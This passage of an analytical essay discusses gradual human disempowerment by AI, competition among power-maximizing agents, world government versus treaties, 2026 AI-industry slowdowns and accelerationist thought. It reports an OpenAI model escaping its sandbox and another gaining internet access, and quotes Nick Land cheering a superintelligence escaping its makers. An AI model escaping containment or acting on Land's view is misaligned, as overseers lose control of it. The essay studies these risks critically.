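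Davidson wrote a similar story when he tried to make the best case for gradual disempowerment. In his version, anybody who wants to compete must use AI systems that keep more than 99 percent of the value for their own purposes. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, and companies stop offering systems that would tell people the truth about it. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. Such half-obedient systems might not last, because people could have millions of fast AI researchers work on making them more reliable.

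He also cannot see why the leaders of a few powerful states and companies would fail to act together once honest AI advisers had warned them. Even if they could reach an agreement, they might not all want one. Another of his critics suggested that a leader might gladly accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years and let his AI system do anything afterwards.

### What wages can and cannot show

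It is hard to tell from economic statistics whether any of this has begun. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025, labour's share of American output had stayed near 60 percent for over a century. That counts against the idea that machines had already made workers unnecessary, but it is weak evidence about the future. In a simple model they adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. Rising wages would therefore be compatible with either a safe or a dangerous future.

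*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) shows how firms could replace people gradually or suddenly, depending on how well people and machines work together. In one version of its model, firms employ both and slowly reduce the proportion of people. In the other, each firm uses only people or only machines, and the firms that employ people go out of business as soon as machines become the cheaper way to produce. In this second case, an economist who looked only at the firms that employ people might see no warning before those firms failed.

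Some evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. According to Jason Collins's summary in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026), the conversations show patterns that undermine users' autonomy, and the potential for this appears to be increasing. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win business while their work reflects human values less faithfully, those values could lose influence even though people still have jobs. But Sharma and colleagues distinguish what happens in conversations from the permanent, society-wide loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. For example, a man who lets a chatbot decide whether he should leave his wife gives up some control over his own life, but his vote counts as much as before.

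Researchers also lack an agreed way to measure the larger loss. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have given up authority. Davidson, however, thinks the slow pace will help, because people will understand the problem much better once it starts and will have powerful AI to help them respond.

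His optimism is reasonable for losses that people can see and reverse, such as a badly run automated tax office, but less reasonable for changes that also remove people's means of objecting, such as an automated police force.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stopped while employers and governments still needed people for much of their work, much of that dependence would remain, but a ten-year pause would only postpone the problem.

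Estimates vary enormously because there is so little to measure. The researcher Andrew Critch wrote in 2024 that he saw an additional 50 percent chance that humanity would go extinct as a result of gradually handing over control after developing human-level AI. His estimate is a personal judgment, as is Davidson's much lower estimate for a somewhat different outcome.

### Losing influence without losing what people value

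Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they explicitly leave aside whether it is just. Their argument is therefore about human influence, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for an institution to uphold human values.

Values can survive after the people who hold them lose influence. A woman with dementia may no longer manage her money or choose her doctor, but if her daughter does these things for her and plays the records she has always loved, much of what she valued remains in her life. Davidson thinks handing decisions to AI could be good for people in a similar way, since a well-designed system might be wiser and less selfish than they are. Refusing to delegate also has drawbacks. Collins points out that statistical prediction can beat human judgment in some fields, as a large body of research has found since the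 psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two in 1954.

Humans could also stay in control while values such as concern for people who cannot compete lose almost all their influence. This would happen if a handful of owners controlled every AI system and cared about nobody else. Davidson thinks such an extreme concentration of power is much more likely than everyone being disempowered. It would be a disaster for most people, but it would not fit the paper's description of humanity as a whole losing control.

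If people lost their influence, they would also lose the ability to correct mistakes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but can no longer affect the direction of civilisation. It counts the loss as permanent only if they also have no realistic way to recover their influence. Such people might live well for centuries, but they could do nothing if their treatment grew worse.

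Their prospects would then depend on whether the systems or owners in charge kept caring about them, and on whether caring put those in charge at a disadvantage. The woman's daughter can look after her because no rival will take the daughter's house if she spends an afternoon playing records. To provide the same afternoon, a guardian in a fierce competition would have to use resources that its rivals were putting into growth, just as the Patrons did for their music.

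## Who or what could restrain competition

A guardian in a fierce competition could look after its ward without losing to its rivals if something changed the terms of competition. Bostrom argues that this is possible in principle because, although evolution made us what we are, no fundamental law prevents us from learning to steer it. He considers steering it either by preventing agents without eudaemonic values from arising or by changing which agents are fittest.

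Bostrom rejects prevention as the main strategy, because minds would go on changing in unexpected ways even if copying were perfect. To rule out every dangerous change, a society might have to forbid personal experiments and all social reorganisation, and he thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people already alive would choose to multiply at the expense of leisure, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. He thinks prevention can still help in particular cases, for example through laws against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

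### Changing what pays

The remaining option is to change the fitness function, meaning the way an agent's traits determine how fast it grows or copies itself. Laws and customs already do this. For example, jailing burglars makes burglary a less successful way of life. Bostrom objects to describing such measures as help for the weak, since a society's rules partly determine who counts as strong.

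Bostrom assumes that outsourcing mental functions is the most efficient way to do many jobs, so a government ban on it would be expensive. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. For example, the whole mind of the upload who translates contracts costs $100 a month, while rented modules cost $60. If the government taxes each set of modules $20 a month and pays each whole mind $20, both can do the work for $80. If modules for bookkeeping cost only $10, they would still be much cheaper than a whole mind, at $30 against $80, so outsourcing would continue where it saves the most. The tax covers the subsidy as long as there are at least as many sets of modules as whole minds.

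Like a guaranteed income for uploads, a generous subsidy could bankrupt the government unless it also limited copying. The government would also need to know which minds deserve the money. If nobody can tell which systems are conscious, it may spend large sums on systems that feel nothing, and companies would soon learn to build the cheapest machines that meet the official definition of a whole mind.

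### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could do it

Suppose the Misers and the Patrons each own half of a country's wealth. Every year the government takes a quarter of a percentage point of growth from the Misers and gives it to the Patrons, so that both families' wealth grows by 4.75 percent. The Patrons then keep their half forever, but a neighbouring country that contains only Misers grows by 5 percent a year. If the two countries start with equal wealth, the mixed country's share of their combined wealth falls to 23 percent in five centuries.

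Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside rivals, could sustain a policy of restraining competition. A singleton could take many forms, including a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code so widely shared that it enforced itself. It might interfere very little in most people's lives. It could even allow risky social experiments, since it could step in later if one turned out badly. Bostrom sees a long historical trend towards political integration, and he thinks that better surveillance, reliable lie detection or a series of disasters could help a singleton form.

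A singleton might also form without anyone planning it, through the war of shifting alliances in which some eudaemonic agents secure permanent protection from the winning side. The winning coalition could enforce basic laws on all its members, so it would itself be a singleton. Bostrom calls this a detour because the survivors could have created a singleton directly, without the weapons, casualties and lost opportunities to work together. He also has to assume that nobody used a weapon that killed everyone.

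This digression somewhat weakens Bostrom's own argument. It implies that less efficient agents might survive even a ruthless, uncontrolled contest if they can make binding promises. But ruthless agents could also use such promises to ally with one another and exclude everyone else. And if agents can commit themselves permanently once a war has started, they could presumably do so beforehand, so a treaty seems at least as natural a remedy as a government.

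### Three ways out

In Assadi's account, any of three conditions might prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Strong multilateral coordination could let many independent powers do the same by agreement. A strong defensive advantage could let each group ignore its competitors.

This weakens Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could restrain competition, though less than it first seems. An alliance that reliably enforces its rules on everyone is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, so his disagreement with Assadi about coordination is partly about words. Assadi admits that the boundary is unclear. He cannot say, for example, whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when the Articles of Confederation loosely united it. Defensive advantage is a real exception, because a group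 that can easily hold its territory doesn't need anyone's agreement.

Assadi takes the trend towards larger units seriously. Life went from single cells to sponges, ant colonies and wolf packs, and human society went from small bands to empires and a global economy. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time the Earth can still support life.

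States could create a world government voluntarily, but the international bodies they have created so far have little power of their own. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear energy from a country it believes is building a bomb, but it cannot make the country stop. But Assadi warns against judging only by existing institutions. In 600, anyone who wondered whether a single state would come to control the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

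A world government could also come about through conquest if one country's economy suddenly outgrew all the others. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to, say, 95 percent. If "similar" means that the country outgrows the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, its share would reach only about 75 percent. Even 95 percent would not guarantee victory. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

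### Agreements without a ruler

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a state manages it or turns it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people often find other solutions. Assadi describes one of her cases, the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places, far enough apart that nobody spoiled a neighbour's catch. They drew lots for the places and each moved along by one every day, so nobody could keep the best place. The fishers enforced the system themselves. Ostrom also studied farmers in Switzerland and Japan who had managed common land for centuries, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines who shared scarce water.

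Ostrom found that arrangements of this kind tend to last where it is clear who belongs, users can watch one another, and penalties start small and rise for repeated offences. These conditions are harder to meet as the group grows. A fisher who finds somebody else in his place knows immediately that someone is cheating and who it is. A government cannot as easily find out what a laboratory on another continent is training, or which of a billion uploads has secretly copied itself.

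Size alone doesn't rule out agreement. Assadi points to the successful worldwide campaign against CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But manufacturers found substitutes, so countries lost little by giving up CFCs. A country that gave up the most efficient kind of worker would lose much more, so it would have a stronger reason to cheat.

Assadi argues that even rational rivals can fail to reach deals that would benefit them all. One reason is that they sometimes cannot reveal the relevant facts. The United States might like to prove that its nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack, but the proof might show an enemy where to aim. Another reason is that they sometimes cannot make binding promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and they consider giving it 60 percent of the disputed land instead of fighting. The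 weaker country may still refuse, because its rival would then be stronger and could come back for the rest.

One proposal is for countries to deposit money that they lose if they break the treaty. In Alexander's lake, a farmer gains $299 a month by switching off his filter. If he has deposited $1,000 and forfeits it when caught, cheating pays only if he goes uncaught for at least four months. Nobody has to collect a fine from him, because the money is already deposited. But someone trustworthy must hold the deposits, and it is hard to think of anyone all the great powers would trust with a sum large enough to deter them. Assadi suggests that cryptography might eventually remove the need for a trusted holder, though at present cryptographic services of this kind mainly help criminals collect ransoms.

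Another idea is for rivals to build "treaty bots" together, robots that would enforce an agreement without further orders. Assadi finds good reason for caution in a 2015 programming contest. Entrants had to write software that would seem to inspect nuclear warheads honestly but would secretly help one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for destroying weapons it had kept. Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to solve such problems by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that if these systems resemble today's, their code may be about as hard to interpret as a brain.

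Agreement would be easier if people came to want the same things. Rich people have less to gain from fighting over another dollar, and better evidence might settle some political disputes. But these hopes depend on agents whose wants can be satisfied or can change in response to evidence, whereas an agent that maximizes power would want the last galaxy as much as the first.

### The AI companies in 2026

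Several AI companies tried to restrain themselves in 2026 while competing with one another, some by pausing on their own. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September another of its models gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The pause had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

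These pauses are weak evidence that a company will give up an advantage for the common good. A firm whose models break out of their containers has its own reasons to stop and make repairs, whether or not anyone else benefits.

A more ambitious effort began on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any leading company could in theory slow down at any time. The companies' proposals still depended on acting together and, to some extent, on regulation. Competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump were all obstacles.

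Acting together also carried a legal risk. Within ten days a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down AI, possibly at the expense of their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Whatever the suit's merits, laws that rightly stop sellers from fixing prices may also discourage them from agreeing on safety.

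On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories met officials again on 3 December and set deadlines. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

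The auditors might do some of the monitoring that the fishers of Alanya did themselves. But the fishers could also enforce their rules, whereas companies can leave a voluntary accord.

Amodei thinks voluntary measures are not enough, and argued in a second essay, on 30 November, that only a law could make every company comply. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Smaller research projects continued, and he said the delay might be longer if security was not good enough by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) lists among his proposals a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. Also on 30 November, OpenAI's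 leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. By then, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws.

This is roughly how Alexander's fish farmers should behave, since each would accept a rule that bound everyone but hesitates to bear the cost alone. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, gave a less flattering explanation. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because small companies cannot absorb the costs of such rules as large ones can. Both explanations may be true, since a rule that slows a race can also protect whoever is in the lead. Anthropic certainly had enough slack for a short delay, having raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the second essay.

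The companies' behaviour suggests that rivals can pause briefly when they have money to spare and good reasons of their own, and that they look to a higher authority when they want a pause to last. It is too early to say whether the companies that paused fell behind because of it. Restraint is also much easier in this case than in the one that worries Bostrom. Half a dozen companies, run by people who say they fear the same disaster, were competing mostly under a government that could bind them all. Agents spreading through space might have no such government, and some might want nothing except growth.

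### Making attack expensive

Some foragers escaped competition with farmers because they lived on remote islands. Assadi gives the example of the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live much as their ancestors did. Distance protected them until sailors could reach the islands. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so far that nothing can travel between them, and distance will protect whoever holds one in the same way. Those with good values could compete as hard as everyone else until then and enjoy their gains afterwards, as Shulman's Eudaimonians planned to. Assadi doubts whether people would give up so much for such a distant reward.

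Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for deliberately speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software, vaccines and air filters that stop the spread of disease. If defence became easy enough, many communities could live in their own way without having to trust a central power to protect them.

This proposal is attractive because most of these tools are worth having even if the rest of the argument is wrong. But they have to work against every kind of attack at once. A town with clean air and secure computers may still fear a blockade or a missile. The protection must also last, and the Andaman Islands were secure only until ships improved. Easy defence also protects bad neighbours, including a dictator who mistreats his own people.

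Defence also doesn't stop faster rivals from taking every unclaimed star. If the aim is for eudaemonic agents to survive, defensive advantage therefore refutes Bostrom's "only". To hold a large share of the universe, though, they must either claim much of it before rivals can claim and defend it, or find a way to stop the race for territory.

Assadi combines his three conditions by multiplying the probability that there will be no world government, the probability that there will be no strong coordination either, and the probability that there will be no strong defensive advantage if both are missing. Someone who gives each a 50 percent chance gets 12.5 percent. This is a minimum, because a world government might exist and still let competition take its course. Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs could dismiss the danger.

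That is a little too strong, since somebody who gives each safeguard an 80 percent chance gets a result of less than 1 percent. The calculation also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three safeguards are missing, which anyone who expects good values to compete successfully would deny. The result is the probability of a future that almost nobody would have chosen, but such a future could still contain human values.

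### Competition inside the singleton

A world government would have no outside rivals, but officials inside it would still compete for promotion, ministries for larger budgets, and companies for favourable laws. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to regulate its internal affairs so that no group could grow strong enough to overturn its constitution. He suggests taxing eudaemonic agents differently from others, and perhaps banning the creation of the most dangerous types of agent.

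Those who pay the higher tax would have a strong reason to take over the office that sets it. If the Misers own half the world's wealth, the annual tax that keeps the Patrons level with them is worth an eighth of a percent of all wealth, and the Misers could profitably spend almost that much every year on lobbying against it. The Patrons would have an equal reason to defend the tax, but less money to spend on doing so because they also fund concerts. The singleton would need institutions that resist this pressure permanently, and no government has yet lasted long enough to show that this is possible.

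Assadi explains that AI systems might help by enforcing the law, since they would not age or die, could check their instructions for errors, and could go back to an earlier version if their goals drifted. Longer human lives could have a similar effect, because leaders who never grew old would never hand over power to successors with different values. Either method would preserve whatever values the founders had, so people who disliked those values could no longer hope for change when their rulers died.

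### Laws for distant stars

Governing across space is harder still. If a colony 1,000 light years away rebelled, the news would take 1,000 years to reach the capital, and the reply would take another 1,000. Bostrom treats this as a technical problem, which the singleton could address by giving all its colonists a basic desire to obey its laws, including a law requiring them to give their descendants the same desire. As technology improved, stricter checks would make the probability of a colony breaking away approach zero.

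Even if each colony's chance of rebelling approaches zero, rebellions may continue because the number of colonies would also grow. Suppose the singleton sends out 1,000 colonies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of rejecting its laws, and the number of colonies doubles every generation. By the eleventh generation there are about a million colonies, and on average one of them will rebel. New rebels would keep appearing unless the chance per colony fell by more than half each generation. A few rebels would not be a disaster if loyal neighbours could contain them, but they might be if they cared only about speed and had open space ahead.

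The founder who carefully inspected his colonies fell behind a careless competitor. A singleton would have no such competitor, so inspections would only delay it, and Bostrom suggests that it could put off settling distant space until it knew how to keep its colonies loyal. This works only if nobody has left already, because a later law could not be enforced on a ship of power-maximizers that had set off a century earlier at nearly the speed of light.

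The singleton might also meet a singleton from another planet. Assadi notes that the problem would return whenever two civilisations from different planets met, and a civilisation that had given up competing might then be at a disadvantage. Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for any other civilisation to be within reach.

### Tyranny and stagnation

Subjects of past tyrannies could see that people lived better elsewhere, and their rulers had to keep up with foreign technology or risk defeat. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a totalitarian world state would face neither problem. It would have no outside world to learn from, but it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make it safer, because avoiding all change is easier for a ruler than working out which changes threaten him. Bostrom concedes that a singleton would increase the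 risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime, and he leaves open whether people should be working towards a singleton now.

Even a well-meaning world government might decay. Hanson has pointed out that living bodies, legal systems, software and firms all seem to rot with age. When a firm becomes too rigid to serve its customers, another firm takes them. If a world government became equally rigid, nothing could replace it. The government could reduce this danger by keeping some competition, such as between businesses for customers and between politicians for votes. Assadi regards such competition as compatible with humanity choosing its future. But some winners might grow strong enough to want different rules.

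Carlsmith thinks both too much and too little control are dangerous. He believes the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least to keep power-maximizers from arising or growing strong. But the restraint also frightens him, and he compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said that one of them would overthrow him. A government that suppressed every new kind of mind that might outgrow it would act similarly. Carlsmith also warns that people who call for more control usually imagine their favourite version of it, and may get one that is incompetent, closed to newcomers or much worse.

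He ends up wanting the right mixture of control and freedom, and admits that this is a rather boring conclusion. It also leaves open the hardest question, which is how much power a government would need to enforce even a narrow rule. The answer may be a great deal. To enforce a ban on creating power-maximizers, a government might have to inspect every computer on which somebody could create one, even though the ban is much narrower than a plan to manage the whole economy.

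Assadi adds that if competition has shaped history so strongly that leaders' choices hardly mattered, leaders who now try to restrain it will probably fail too. He doesn't conclude that nobody should try, but he suggests that promoting treaties may be wiser than promoting a world government. A failed treaty can leave its members free to try again, whereas a world government that became a tyranny might never let them. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how bad an uncontrolled future would be.

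## Whether the outcome would be a loss

Some people do not think an uncontrolled future would be bad, and a few would welcome it. Their case mixes two claims. One is that whatever wins the competition is good, or at least better than what it replaces. The other is that the outcome may well be bad, but trying to prevent it would be worse. Someone who loves the Patrons' music could reject the first claim and accept the second. She would be sorry to lose the concerts but might still refuse to give any government permanent power to hold back the Misers.

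### Intelligence as an end in itself

The English philosopher Nick Land comes closest to making the first claim. Matthew d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* dates Land's best-known sentence, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", to 1994. Land was then teaching at Warwick University, where he helped found a group that developed accelerationism. The theory's central idea, as Monica Sobchak explains in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, was that capitalism has no alternative, so people should speed it up instead of resisting it.

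In later blog posts, Land attacked the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, a machine far cleverer than us might care only about paperclips. Land argues that such goals do not last, and that the only final goals that matter are those useful to every agent, such as survival, resources and more intelligence. He thinks an intelligence that works to improve itself will outcompete one that serves any other purpose. Malcolm Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, discusses this reversal of means and ends, in which acquiring resources becomes the goal and other human values give way to it. Carlsmith fears the reversal because it would produce power-maximizers, but Land welcomes it, and in one post he cheers on an imaginary superintelligence that escapes from its makers.

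He defends this attitude by arguing that selection produced everything we cherish, through countless deaths. He thinks anything that escapes selection degenerates, which is a harsher version of Millidge's view of slack. But even if selection produced everything of value, more selection might not produce more of it, just as a sculptor who makes a statue by cutting away stone can ruin it by cutting too much.

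Land's most interesting argument adapts a thought experiment in which Gandhi opposes killing and so refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he could not foresee until he took it. Land thinks that refusing this pill means trusting something other than intelligence to work out what is right, and that nobody can defend the refusal without relying on the thinking it limits.

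Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first think harder about which values he would be willing to lose. He can also trust his current reasoning without trusting what a drug would turn it into. Land is probably right that a much cleverer Gandhi would want different things, but Land needs a further argument to show that those things would be better.

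Christiano's reply also applies to Land's prediction. A woman who wants to fund concerts for a million years has good reason to become more intelligent first, so an agent that wants only intelligence has no obvious advantage over her. Land could answer that she would stop caring about concerts as she became more intelligent. That may happen, but nobody has observed such minds, so it is a guess.

At other times Land argues that people cannot stop the process. Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch* (2019) quotes a passage from his essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* in which he expects people to see the process as a problem and call for action, and asks in reply whether they are only now thinking of starting. In 2025 he told Sobchak that the present acceleration "isn't progress", and that all people can do is cooperate with the process rather than resist it. This is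 closer to resignation than to praise. The advice is also odd, because if resistance makes no difference, cooperation presumably makes none either. In the same interview he said that he likes liberalism and worries that mass immigration may destroy it, so he too has things he would like to save.

### Trusting competition

Land's admirers include the technology investor Marc Andreessen, who, according to Sobchak, lists him as a "patron saint" of his thinking. Land also influenced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a more cheerful movement founded by the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The investor Joe Lonsdale describes e/acc as Verdon's response to movements that spread distrust of technology.

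In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Verdon and his allies argue from physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy and disperse it. In their view, living things do this by multiplying, intelligent ones by finding new sources of energy, and capitalism by moving resources to the organisations that make the most of them. The movement wants to follow this "will of the universe" towards larger and cleverer civilisations, and it has no particular allegiance to biological life.

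A reader commented with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses, explaining that the universe wants her to die so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger creatures. The story is unkind but fair, because a physical tendency is not a reason to do anything. Thermodynamics also cannot show that a favoured change will happen soon. At room temperature it favours graphite over diamond, yet diamonds last for centuries.

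The movement's case against central control is stronger and does not depend on the physics. Planners rely on simple models of a society too complicated to predict. Information gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy, and one corrupt person at the top can damage everything below. Verdon and his allies would prefer many communities with different rules, competing for members and money. This case supports the claim that preventing the outcome could be worse than the outcome itself. But it counts more heavily against detailed management than against a few firm rules, because a government can forbid slavery without being able to predict next year's demand for steel.

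They also appeal to a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they take as a reason to keep society varied. A simple version follows from the replicator equation. If each variant's growth rate fᵢ stays the same, the average growth rate f̄ changes like this:

df̄/dt = Σ xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the growth rates, which measures how far they differ from the average. The more the growth rates differ, the faster the average rises. Suppose the Misers, growing at 5 percent, and the Patrons, growing at 4.5 percent, each own half of all wealth. The average growth rate is then 4.75 percent and at first rises by about 0.0006 percentage points a year. It keeps rising towards 5 percent as the Patrons' share falls towards zero.

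So the whole improvement in this example is the disappearance of music. Variety disappears too, because the variance is zero once everyone is a Miser. Selection removes the differences that e/acc wants to preserve, so a society that values variety needs something else to create or protect it. New inventions and beliefs create variety, but not necessarily as fast as fierce competition removes it.

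Verdon and his allies want consciousness to survive. They suggest that any sufficiently advanced intelligence will be conscious, and that "zombie" intelligences, which are not, would lose to those that are. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a critical essay, defends Verdon against the charge that he doesn't care about consciousness, and identifies this prediction as a central point of disagreement. The *Notes* give no evidence for the prediction, and nobody knows whether consciousness would persist under competition. If the prediction is wrong, e/acc would be speeding up what its own founders would consider a disaster.

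### Descendants who disagree with us

Hanson accuses people who fear AI of treating it as an alien "other" because its values may differ from ours. Our distant human descendants would probably have strange values too, and few people think this entitles us to control them. Most Athenians of Plato's time accepted slavery, and if they had been able to fix their values forever, people would still own slaves. Anyone who wants to make today's values permanent has to explain why they are free of such mistakes when earlier values were not.

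More recently, though, Hanson has begun to worry about how values change. In a talk at the 2024 Manifest conference he warned about "cultural drift", and according to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, he said he was scared. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he called cultural evolution humanity's superpower and said "we broke it". He argues that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. Once there were many separate cultures, and famine and war removed those with harmful customs. In the last few centuries they have merged into far fewer, which face much less famine and war. Their customs still change, but selection between cultures no longer removes the harmful changes.

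Suppose a billion people live in ten isolated cultures of equal size, and every couple in one of them starts to have only one child. That culture halves in each generation, so after ten generations it has only about 100,000 people, and the other nine fill the gap. But if all one billion people belong to a single culture when the custom spreads, only about a million people are left in the whole world after ten generations, with no neighbours to replace those lost.

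Bostrom worries that selection will be too strong for human values to survive, while Hanson worries that it has become too weak to keep cultures healthy. Hanson can consistently accept that descendants will differ from us and still insist that something must remove the changes that lead to collapse. He was still making this case in a 2026 talk, *Cultural Drift*.

His writing shows that he cares how selection works and what it destroys, and he does not conclude that people should welcome whatever survives. He writes on his blog *Overcoming Bias* that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt "besides mass death and fragmentation". In an essay that *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes, he describes feeling "betrayed and adrift" because he has lost trust in a culture he deeply loves.

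When a culture dies out, its music is lost too, so people who want their values to last cannot ignore whether those values help their holders survive. But survival is only a minimum requirement. In the study of Western women that Bostrom cites, those with a university education had fewer children. A culture might therefore maintain its population by keeping girls out of school, and many people would consider that a worse fate for their values than a smaller population.

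### Winning without deserving to

Bostrom asks us to imagine a doomsday plague that kills every mammal. The plague would have proved fitter than we are, but nobody would call that outcome good. He uses the example to counter views that few people defend openly but many may half believe, such as that we should defer to the "natural order" or that might makes right.

The plague example refutes the inference that winners deserve to win because they won. Land and Verdon can partly answer it by pointing out that a plague is not intelligent and builds nothing, but then they are judging winners by a standard other than victory, which they must defend. Land also argues that we have no position outside evolution from which to judge, because it produced every part of us. This doesn't follow, since evolution also produced the brains we use for arithmetic, and we can still notice when a sum is wrong.

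Bostrom compares treating intelligence or capital as the standard of value to extreme nationalism. Most people think a company or a state matters only because it serves creatures that can feel, and they will close down a company that serves nobody without feeling guilty. Extreme nationalists are an exception, because they believe the nation is entitled to human sacrifice even when no human need would be served. Someone who would give up every conscious being for a larger economy or a cleverer machine is demanding a similar sacrifice.

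Hanson's comparison with descendants needs a different reply. Someone can accept that values will change without accepting a future in which nobody is left to value anything. An Athenian who visited a modern city might be appalled by its customs, but he would still find people falling in love, burying their parents and arguing about justice, and he might come to see why they live as they do. In the "uninhabited" society that Bostrom describes, he would find nobody whose life was going well or badly. Changing his values would not help him see that society as worthwhile, because nothing in it would matter to anyone living there.

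That reply is decisive against an empty world, but weaker against one full of conscious beings who merely differ from us. The workers in "All-Work-And-No-Fun" fall between these cases because they exist and can be harmed, but have lost most of what we would want for them. Hanson could fairly ask whether people who object to such lives are judging the workers' welfare or only expressing their own taste.

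### A world like nature

Some thinkers expect goodness and power to coincide. Carlsmith cites the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who saw evolution as the universe's progress towards God. Carlsmith recalls that Teilhard was so confident of this progress that he did not think an asteroid could wipe us out before it was complete. Carlsmith doesn't share that faith, but he thinks critics may be too gloomy about a world of power-maximizers. He regrets calling them "locusts", because the word makes them sound like mindless pests.

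Agents competing to spread through space would need to build ships, solve new problems and outwit rivals, so they would probably have to be extremely intelligent and keep learning. At a 2025 talk by Carlsmith on the subject in San Francisco, an audience member objected that a clever agent might release a stupid, fast-growing blight at every galaxy. Carlsmith answered that a blight would struggle against intelligent opponents, though he allowed that something unintelligent might hold its ground in some conditions.

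Variety might survive as well. People find a universe of paperclips depressing in large part because it is the same everywhere. Like Millidge, Carlsmith doubts that competition must lead to such uniformity. He points out that a shark beats a gorilla in the sea but loses to it on land. A competitive universe might have endlessly changing ways of life.

He leaves open whether consciousness would survive, and he is more doubtful about other good things. He finds it harder to believe that pleasure would come with getting what one wants. He also doubts some people's hope that whatever works well will be beautiful, as a gazelle is, because he does not find missiles beautiful and thinks factories are only all right. Cooperation may be useful, but kindness to the weak often isn't, and there would still be wars.

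He suggests that we might feel about such a world much as we feel about nature now. This offers limited reassurance, because people disagree about whether nature is good. A walker may see a meadow full of life, while a biologist may think of parasites, or of the cod, which lays millions of eggs even though only about two survive to breed in a stable population. If most young animals can suffer, nature may contain more misery than joy. Carlsmith himself thinks we should not simply let unrestrained competition happen, because it could plausibly be terrible.

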